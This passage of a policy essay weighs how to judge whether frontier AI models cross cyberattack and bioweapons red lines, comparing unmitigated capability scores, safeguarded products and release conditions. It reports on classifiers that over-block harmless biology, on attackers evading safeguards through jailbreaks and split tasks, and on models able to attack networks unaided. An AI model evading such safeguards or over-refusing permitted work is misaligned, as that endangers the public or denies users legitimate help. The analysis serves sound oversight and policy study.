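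The argument is weak against the conditional version, because a developer can then end the halt by adding safeguards. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A developer is more likely to accept that increase if the alternative is to stop.

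### Would every strong model cross?

Cyberattacks require many of the same skills as good programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out where it will break. A company that trains a better general model is therefore likely to make it better at cyberattacks too, even without intending to. Models from two companies completed AISI's 32-step attack within weeks of each other. A strict rule applied to models without safeguards in 2026 would have stopped the leading general-purpose systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, along with all the harmless work people do with them.

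One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, warned, "Setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development." The interviews were about red lines for AI systems that do AI research, but the same worry applies to red lines for cyberattacks.

The line may be in the right place even if many models would cross it. If several companies have built systems that can take over a business network unaided, they have built what the Beijing group wanted to prevent. But the objection shows that a strict rule would be extremely expensive, and that companies and governments might abandon it the first time it applied to a valuable model.

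Defenders of this view could set the line higher, at something like OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra reached and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. But then a model able to attack only badly protected organisations would pass. Or they could keep the line where it is and accept a conditional halt. The rule would then apply to many models without banning them, but it would cause delays like Astra's, which lasted weeks.

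The objection is weaker for weapons. Astra is among the strongest general models but fell short on every test close to biological design, so general strength does not yet guarantee that a model will cross the weapons red line. Developers can also try to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which probably harms a general-purpose model less than losing the ability to find faults in code would.

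A company under commercial pressure will also find it harder to argue its way past a crude rule than a flexible one, though the crude rule will stop some projects that better judgment would have allowed. Another participant in the interview study, a former researcher at a leading AI company, described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

### Safeguards can be switched off

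Classifiers and account rules protect the public only while the company keeps them on. Anthropic lifts the cyber classifiers for its Glasswing partners deliberately, and for good reasons. OpenAI's framework also describes a situation in which the company might require less of itself. If a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own, provided that:

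- this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- it announced the change publicly;
- it remained more protective than the rival.

A competitor's decision could therefore make a product less safe even if the product's weights stayed the same. In principle, a government could also compel a company to hand over a version without safeguards, for instance for cyber operations, and the public might never find out. An unmitigated score is measured without safeguards, so it would cover all these cases.

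Still, regulators license nuclear reactors with their safety systems in place, even though engineers can disable those systems, and they inspect the plant and control changes to it. OpenAI's framework has a more modest rule that the company must reassess a model if it wants to let customers fine-tune it or to release its weights, and the old assessment no longer fits. This approach is reasonable when the company decides on the change and has to report it, but it fails when the company loses control, because a jailbreak can bypass the safeguards without anyone's permission and nobody can recall weights that have been stolen or openly released.

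### Comparing one company with another

AISI can test models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same practice network and compare how far each one gets. The companies' safeguards are much harder to compare, because they work in different ways and change after launch, and because companies have reasons to keep the details from attackers. An international red line needs a common measure, and a score for the model without safeguards is easier to agree on than a score for the deployed product.

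Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on 98 statements. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed that it remains unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which level of capability (1.13). If nobody knows which safeguards are adequate, scoring the deployed product leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to sell it.

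But capability scores also depend on judgement. They vary with the token budget, the tools and any refusals that remain, and a company that expects a high score to halt its training has a reason not to test thoroughly. The experts agreed slightly more strongly that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). A participant in the interview study said that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was meant to capture.

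Jackson and colleagues go further and call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on who attacks and how well the target is defended. Anterola and colleagues also want common thresholds, but would base them on expected harm and release conditions. A model scored without safeguards gets the same score whether it is kept inside the company or anyone can download it, so the score can rank models by capability but not companies by the danger they create.

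### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose a developer must choose between halting and going ahead with safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail and a catastrophe follows, *L* the loss from the catastrophe, and *D* the loss from halting. If halting prevents the catastrophe, it has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*.

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If, for illustration, a failure would cause $500 billion in damage and halting would cost $10 billion, halting is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 2%. For a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 0.1%.

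Nobody can currently measure the failure rate of safeguards that precisely, since attackers keep looking for methods that the testers did not try. A low error rate on a sample of requests therefore proves little, as the OECD post points out about jailbreaks. When the possible loss is enormous and the chance of failure is unknown, it can be sensible to act as if the safeguards did not exist. But good evidence that the chance of failure was low enough would remove the reason to halt, so the argument supports ignoring safeguards only until such evidence exists.

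This argument is also more persuasive for weapons than for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework warns that a new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences against it. After a cyberattack, engineers can often repair the software and restore the data, though not always before people are hurt.

Halting a model also means losing whatever good it would have done. In cybersecurity that good is considerable, because the ability to find a flaw also helps the people who want to fix it. OpenAI argued in August that models like Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model, introduced in November, that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. The company is expanding access to it for trusted defenders.

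Finding flaws is hard to separate in practice from carrying out attacks, although the Beijing line forbids only the latter and a purely defensive model could in theory stay within it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, which takes much of the skill an attacker needs.

How much defenders would lose also depends on who else halts. If every developer stopped, attackers would have to do without the new models too. If only one company stopped, its customers would lose a means of defence while attackers waited for a rival's model. The Beijing group proposed international audits and conditions on market access to deal with this, neither of which a single company can put in place.

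Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. This precedent doesn't fully fit the strict view, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows laboratories to keep dangerous pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines. It bans them when no such purpose justifies the type or quantity.

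## The case for scoring the product as deployed

An AI model makes an attack more likely or more damaging only if somebody can use it for the attack. If Fable 5 blocks every request for help with a weapon, its customers are no closer to having one, even if the model could have helped them without its safeguards. On this view, the developer has stayed within the red line. Similarly, inspectors check who has the keys to a hospital pharmacy because it holds enough morphine to kill many people.

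This reasoning fits the Beijing red line on weapons well, because an ability that safeguards block adds nothing to what people could already do. It fits the red line on cyberattacks only if the classifiers count as part of the "system".

The product's score also reflects changes that a capability score misses. If Anthropic switched off all of Fable 5's classifiers, the unmitigated model's score would stay the same, although the public would be in more danger.

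### OpenAI's two scores

The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) contains the clearest early version of this rule. OpenAI rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. It planned to run the same tests on each model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). It would sometimes fine-tune the pre-mitigation version for the misuse being tested.

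OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigation. Once a model reached "high" before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. It makes sense to base security on the score before mitigation, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

By OpenAI's definition, a "medium" product could still give experts meaningfully better help with creating a known weapon. The rating became "high" if a model could do the same for anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI was therefore prepared to sell a product that gave some help with weapons, provided that it helped only people who already had much of the necessary knowledge.

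In May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company can therefore release a model that crosses a threshold if the safeguards are adequate. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company decides for itself what "adequately" means.

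OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company's April 2025 framework replaced the double score with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers the unmitigated model. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work against each, and the risk that remains after safeguards (the residual risk). OpenAI can release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

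The new reports correct a weakness in the double score, which gives a low mark to a product that refuses test questions even if a simple jailbreak would unlock it. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation too, but the Safeguards Report directly assesses how well each safeguard works. In exchange, OpenAI gave up its fixed ceiling. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, and it attached no number to "sufficiently."

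Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get the dangerous help, that the people with access are trustworthy, or that monitoring will stop an attacker before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. In the last case the product helps the attacker for a while, so the claim that a blocked ability uplifts nobody doesn't cover everything OpenAI would count as safe.

### What the laws assess

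Lawmakers in California and New York want companies to consider both the model without safeguards and the safeguards themselves, and the European Union's code of practice takes the same approach. None of them bases the decision only on the model's score without safeguards.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which is a question about the unmitigated model. It must also explain how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The release decision therefore concerns the model with its safeguards, but the law doesn't set a standard that the combination must meet.

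SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to both red lines. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Because the risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from deploying it, a company that assessed only its public product would miss part of what the law covers.

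New York's RAISE Act started out differently, with a test of the deployed product. As first enacted in December 2025, it barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state amended the act in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the framework duties and the definition of catastrophic risk now copy California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

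The EU code, a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act, goes into more detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies to define risk tiers by capability and to state which safeguards each tier requires. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for safeguards that attackers might get around or switch off. It must also give the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model's abilities drawn out in full. (Yoshua Bengio, of the IDAIS meetings, chaired one of the drafting groups.)

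The code defines "model" unusually broadly. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, the word generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. A European regulator can therefore ask about the helpful-only version even if no customer ever uses it. But the final decision depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

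The code also pushes companies towards estimating harm, which they must do to score the product as deployed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises the usual practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds, because this measures what a model can do and not how much risk it creates.

### A safety case for safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once the model has the ability, the developer needs an argument about its safeguards instead. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote such an argument for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute or the nonprofit Redwood Research.

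The imaginary company knows that its unmitigated model could help novices cause large-scale harm by one particular route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company has to show that its product adds less expected harm than a fixed threshold, which it can state in deaths or dollars a year. It proceeds as follows:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need.
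2. A red team, which the company pays to get around the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The company records the time each member spends and grades every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unmitigated model's).
3. The company adds the time that attackers would lose when it bans their accounts. A separate team measures how hard it is to open new ones.
4. Specialists estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed with no AI model and with the unmitigated one.
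5. The company calculates the expected harm with the product on sale and subtracts the harm it would expect without the product.

For each situation, the expected harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

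The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a novice can make *Q* useful requests a day to the unmitigated model, and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* requests past the safeguards. If *s* is the chance of success with the safeguarded product, then

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

where *p* is now the chance with the unmitigated model. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and may give up first.

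Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make two attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and that a successful attempt causes $100 billion in damage. Suppose also that getting past the safeguards doubles the time each request takes. Attackers would then get as much done in 60 days with the product as in 30 days with the unmitigated model.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected damage a year | Added by the model |
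|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | $2 billion | None |
| Unmitigated model | 5% | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Safeguarded product | 2% | $4 billion | $2 billion |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added damage. Whether the remaining $2 billion is acceptable depends on the threshold, and the figure depends on guesses. If there were four attempts a year instead of two, every amount would double. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that a company will keep raising false alarms if it is too cautious in every estimate.

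The company keeps working on its safeguards after release, because many more people then start looking for weaknesses. The red team keeps attacking and can buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete the harmful tasks.

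That delay makes the method much better suited to biological weapons than to cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra needed only 29 hours to build its browser attack, so a month would be far too long to leave a jailbreak open. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well for harms that take few requests or happen quickly. Part of their argument also assumes that the model can't cause large-scale harm by itself, which is hard to defend for a model that can take over a network unaided.

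The example would be hard to apply to Mythos 5, even for weapons. The imaginary company claims that its model gives dangerous help only to novices, while Anthropic thinks the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. A safety case for Fable 5 would have to cover those teams too, using a red team with comparable skill and funding. It would also need a separate argument about theft, since Anthropic believes a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unsafeguarded biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

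### Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards on

Anthropic's cyber results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, show how far apart the scores can be. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8 and modestly above Mythos Preview. Fable 5's classifiers pass cyber tasks to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 "performs similarly to that model".

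If the cyberattack red line lies between the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 has crossed it and Fable 5 has not. This is a fair description for ordinary customers, because if they ask Fable 5 to break into a network, they get at most the help Opus 4.8 could give.

But this comparison mainly shows that the classifiers detect cyber tasks. A skilled attacker would disguise the task or split it into harmless-looking pieces, which is why Anthropic also ran red-team exercises. It judged the cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. The product's match with Opus 4.8 therefore holds when the safeguards work, and the safety case must also account for the chance that they fail.

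The comparison is also relative, since Fable 5 is within the red line only if Opus 4.8 is. Anthropic designed the fallback to use the newest Opus model, and by August flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5. Each new fallback model could increase the capabilities available to the public through Fable 5, even if Anthropic doesn't change Fable's weights or classifiers, so anyone scoring the product would have to test the fallback model as well.

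### The developer as examiner

The company that wants to sell the product usually decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendation. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, outside experts test the safeguards only if the company thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies following the EU code also choose how much risk is acceptable. They must set that level in advance, which at least makes it harder to change just before a launch.

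Confidence in safeguards can also lead developers to test the underlying model less thoroughly. Anthropic says that when it has the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has passed a capability threshold, because less depends on the answer. This is reasonable if the protections work, but if they fail, the company will know less about the model it has released. For Mythos 5, however, Anthropic did publish assessments against both of its weapons thresholds.

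Outside testing would answer much of this objection. OpenAI promised independent audits of its scores in 2023. Samwald and colleagues go further and ask companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to both the released model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators with both versions could check how much dangerous ability the safeguards have to hold back and how much gets through. A company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. SB 53 has a weaker remedy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

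### The loosening of August 2026

A product can also change after it has passed a test. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. This changed the safeguards, so a test of the model without them would not have detected it.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules that teach the classifier what to allow, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. After that, people could get help understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because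 the same work can serve medicine or weapons.

At the June launch, Anthropic had also said it aimed to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. By August, the blocking had become a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), and some users complained that sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Such complaints put commercial pressure on a company to loosen its safeguards, even when it also has good reasons to do so.

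One reply is that the 85% figure doesn't measure false negatives, the dangerous requests that a classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. If the new one stops 85% fewer, the 150 it stops could include all five or none. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate.

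A second reply is that the wide margin of harmless topics Anthropic used to block also gave some protection. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier that blocks almost all biology will stop many of these requests, whereas a narrower one has to recognize them. Anthropic says its new classifier is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. That is plausible, and questions about symptoms and lab results probably offer a weapon-maker very little. The added risk may well be small, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the classifier's miss rate.

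Another safeguard on Fable 5 had changed within two days of launch. On June 10, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's plan to reduce, without telling users, the model's effectiveness at building rival AI systems. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced this with a fallback to an Opus model. The safeguard was unrelated to weapons, but hidden interventions like it would make a product hard to score, because a tester who saw a poor result could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the company had suppressed it.

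Defenders of the product view can reply that a score should change when the danger changes. On this view, the August loosening is a reason to test the product again, and only a test of the product could show whether the public had gained any dangerous help. This works only if a change to the safeguards triggers a new assessment. Under the EU code, a company must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think its safeguards have become materially less effective. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, but largely leaves it to the developer to decide what qualifies. A developer could argue that retraining a separate classifier does not modify the model, because the model's weights stay the same.

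## Scoring capability and release conditions together

Under the third answer, a score applies to a set of weights together with a release condition, so the same weights can cross a red line under one condition but not another. Anyone asking whether Mythos 5 has crossed the weapons line would first have to specify the kind of access.

### Two scores, four outcomes

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed part of this answer in March 2025. They want companies to report a model's scores both with and without safeguards, because the two together indicate which form of release is suitable.

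| | Product refuses reliably | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Hosted access or open weights | Release possible, but fix the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability found | Hosted access with restrictions, no open weights | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

Fable 5 belongs in the lower left cell if its safeguards work. The company may then sell access through its own servers, but it must not publish the weights and must protect them from theft. Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, fall between selling access and publishing the weights. Bowen and colleagues would allow them only with highly reliable safeguards, since customers can use the extra training to remove the model's refusals.

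They illustrated the scheme with four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were worded so harmlessly that the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that a weapon-maker might send. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe and counted how often each model helped.

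| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and called both figures arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeded both. o1 scored about as high on chemistry knowledge but refused far more often, so hosted access seemed acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with broader access. Both scores were needed to tell o1 apart from the other models, because it was similar to GPT-4o on knowledge and to Gemini on refusals.

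The verdicts depend heavily on the cut-offs. In the original paper, Bowen and colleagues also tried an 80% limit for knowledge, under which none of the four models counts as dangerous and GPT-4o moves from "no release" to "release, but fix the safeguards". Half of 39 requests is only about 20 answers, and no chemistry quiz can establish where real help with a weapon begins. The example shows how the two scores combine and was not meant to assess the safety of the four models.

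A model that lacks a dangerous ability is within the red line under any release condition. A model's refusal score therefore affects the verdict only if capability tests find the ability or may have missed it. Bowen and colleagues argue that refusals are still worth testing in a model shown to lack the ability, because the score helps the developer prepare for its next, more capable model. That is a good reason to report both scores, but it has no bearing on whether the present model has crossed a red line.

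### Expected harm and exposure

Bowen and colleagues distinguish mainly between hosted access and open weights, and treat each score as simply good or bad. Anterola and colleagues use a finer scale. For cyberattacks, they estimate the extra harm that attackers would do in a year with the model's help:

*H* = *s* × *N* × *P* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of additional attempts the model makes possible, *P* is their success rate, and *D* is the average damage from a success. The exposure factor, *s*, depends on the release condition and is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers. Anterola and colleagues calculate this for ten kinds of attack and add up the results.

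Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The calculation supposes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and supposes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000. The success rate is 60%, because the model completed AISI's practice network in 6 of 10 attempts. At $4 million for each success, the model adds

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

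Phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, adds $19.2 billion. All ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion with public access.

| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | About 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
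| Inside the company only | Close to zero | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a $1 billion benchmark taken from California's SB 53. The figures for the same model are above the benchmark in the first three rows and below it in the last two.

Reversing the calculation shows how much exposure a company could allow. Dividing the $1 billion limit by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so exposure must fall to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. Cutting exposure by 90% would still leave $6.8 billion of added harm, almost seven times the limit. Cutting it by 99% would leave $0.68 billion, which is within the limit but would exceed a stricter benchmark of $500 million.

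A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests doesn't cut exposure by 90%, because an attacker can try again. Anterola and colleagues split the exposure factor into five parts:

*s* = *A* × *C* × *T* × *M* + *L*

*A* is the access that attackers can get, *C* is how much of the model's ability they can still use, and *T* is how much work they can get through. *M* is the chance that monitoring misses them, and *L* is leakage around all these controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attackers get in, keep 80% of the ability and work at half speed, and that monitoring misses half of them. Multiplying these gives an exposure of 1%, which is within the limit. But if leakage, which better vetting would not remove, adds another 1%, the total is 2% and the expected harm is almost $1.4 billion.

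Fable 5 comes closest to the row for public access with safety filters. That row assumes filters remove only about 42% of the exposure, but Anthropic's classifiers may remove much more. Only tests of its actual safeguards could justify moving Fable 5 to another row.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of these inputs are guesses by Anterola and colleagues, as they stress repeatedly. They have no measurements to support the exposure factors. Their ranking of the release conditions is plausible, but they assumed it in the calculation, so it is not a finding.

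The firmest input is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and even this could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every result rises or falls with that estimate. At $100 billion, a company would need to cut exposure by about 93% to stay under $1 billion, while at $1 trillion, a 99% cut would still leave almost $1.4 billion.

The 60% success rate is probably too high for attacks on real companies, since AISI's practice network had no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of a complete attack phase by phase, from getting in to demanding money, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that the two estimates conflict but don't resolve the difference. They also leave out any benefit to defenders.

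A more serious problem for judging the Beijing red line is that about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and simple malware, mostly committed by people with modest skills. A model that had never completed AISI's practice network would still add $49.9 billion by the same calculation. With public access, it would far exceed the $1 billion benchmark even though nobody had seen it carry out a full attack by itself. The total therefore measures how much AI might add to cybercrime in general, not the autonomous, costly attacks that the red line describes.

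The benchmark doesn't match the law either. SB 53 concerns a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up largely of small frauds. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would add up to $1 billion without any of them being a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the total only as a rough reference. A closer match would be the yearly chance that releasing a model leads to an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, but they don't estimate it.

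Better data may be hard to get. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on estimating AI risks, report that the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to establish what would have happened without it. The inputs to a risk estimate may also depend on one another. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be linked, and most current risk models treat every pair as independent.

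None of this makes the third answer wrong, but it does mean that neither a company nor a critic could use the calculation to prove whether the company's product is within the line. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

### A threshold that needs no dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues also propose a series of cyber thresholds that every company would share. A model would reach the lowest if it completed all 32 steps of AISI's practice network at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed set of tools and a number of attempts that the testers announce in advance. The group chose this threshold because no model had completed the network before 2026. Higher thresholds would cover finding security flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish.

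To decide whether a model's success rate is "distinguishable from zero", testers calculate the range of true success rates compatible with their result. The model reaches the threshold if the bottom of that range is above zero. With the method Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is always enough to meet this condition. The verdict can therefore still depend on one lucky attempt, which they want the rule to prevent.

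That may be acceptable, because a model is unlikely to finish 32 steps by accident. But it makes the result depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of reaching the threshold if testers run it 10 times, and about a 92% chance if they run it 50 times. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would prefer to run fewer attempts.

Release conditions don't matter at this stage. A model that reaches the threshold gets stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, and the release decision comes afterwards. The scheme therefore resembles the early-warning thresholds from Venice. In April 2026 it would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic has no cyber threshold of its own.

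### Why the method fails for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and found too little data to set a threshold. There have been almost no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers have no yearly count of attempts, observed success rate or measure of typical damage. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

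Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. AI has so far helped most with planning and other work that depends on information. If attackers already succeed at one stage 80% of the time, help with that stage can raise their overall chance by at most a quarter. A larger increase would have to come from the stages that depend on materials and practical skill, where evidence of AI's effect is weakest. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are lowering these barriers.

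They can therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. It might apply once a model doubled an attacker's overall chance of success, after allowing for uncertainty, if the gain came from the practical stages. Anthropic has used a similar figure in trials comparing the plans people write with and without a model. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's signal of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic published no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

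Differences in exposure between attackers create another difficulty for the weapons line. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting reduces the exposure from unskilled criminals to 0.1% of its public level, but the exposure from states only to 9%, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. They made these guesses for cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. The well-resourced actors whom Mythos 5 might help are also the most likely to get through vetting, which a single average for all attackers would hide.

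Without usable numbers, companies have combined capability and release conditions by judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards.

### The Shanghai scheme

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own scheme with the consultancy Concordia AI. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to 18 models. The lab considers three things together: the environment where the model is used, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a realistic scenario that could lead to one.

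The yellow line comes from an earlier paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed it as an early warning. Models below it would need only basic testing, and models above it would need stricter checks and safety measures. In the 2025 report the two lines divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep watching it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
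- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Safeguards can therefore end a suspension, as they can under OpenAI's rule for Critical models.

For cyberattacks, the laboratory's examples of an environment include a criminal group's anonymous servers, a network of hijacked computers, and a secret state operation with its own stock of unknown software flaws. These describe the attacker's resources more than the developer's choice of release. A developer can decide whether to publish a model's weights but not what equipment an attacker owns. An assessor who wanted separate verdicts on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have to add the release condition to the scheme.

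The threat source is the more useful addition. On the project's website, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* separates misuse by outsiders from cases in which the model itself undermines human control. Vetting customers helps only against misuse. The Beijing cyberattack line covers both threats, since it applies to any AI system that can attack autonomously, whether or not a person asked it to.

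In July 2025, the laboratory found no model over a red line, and none over the yellow line for cyberattacks. It could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Its summary table gives one result for each kind of experiment, covering open and closed models together, so the table takes less account of release conditions than the scheme does. The results are also too old to apply to Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in February and gave the spread of open models as one reason. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, open ones accounted for about a third of all use by late 2025.

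### What an inspector would have to check

Suppose a company argues that its model is dangerous in itself but within the line as released. An inspector would first need to test the unmitigated model, with a fixed budget and fixed tools. The rest of the work concerns access, and Anterola and colleagues list most of what it would involve:

- how often identity checks let through someone they should reject;
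- how many dangerous requests get past the refusals and classifiers when skilled people attack them;
- how much misuse the monitoring misses, and how much an attacker can do before the company notices;
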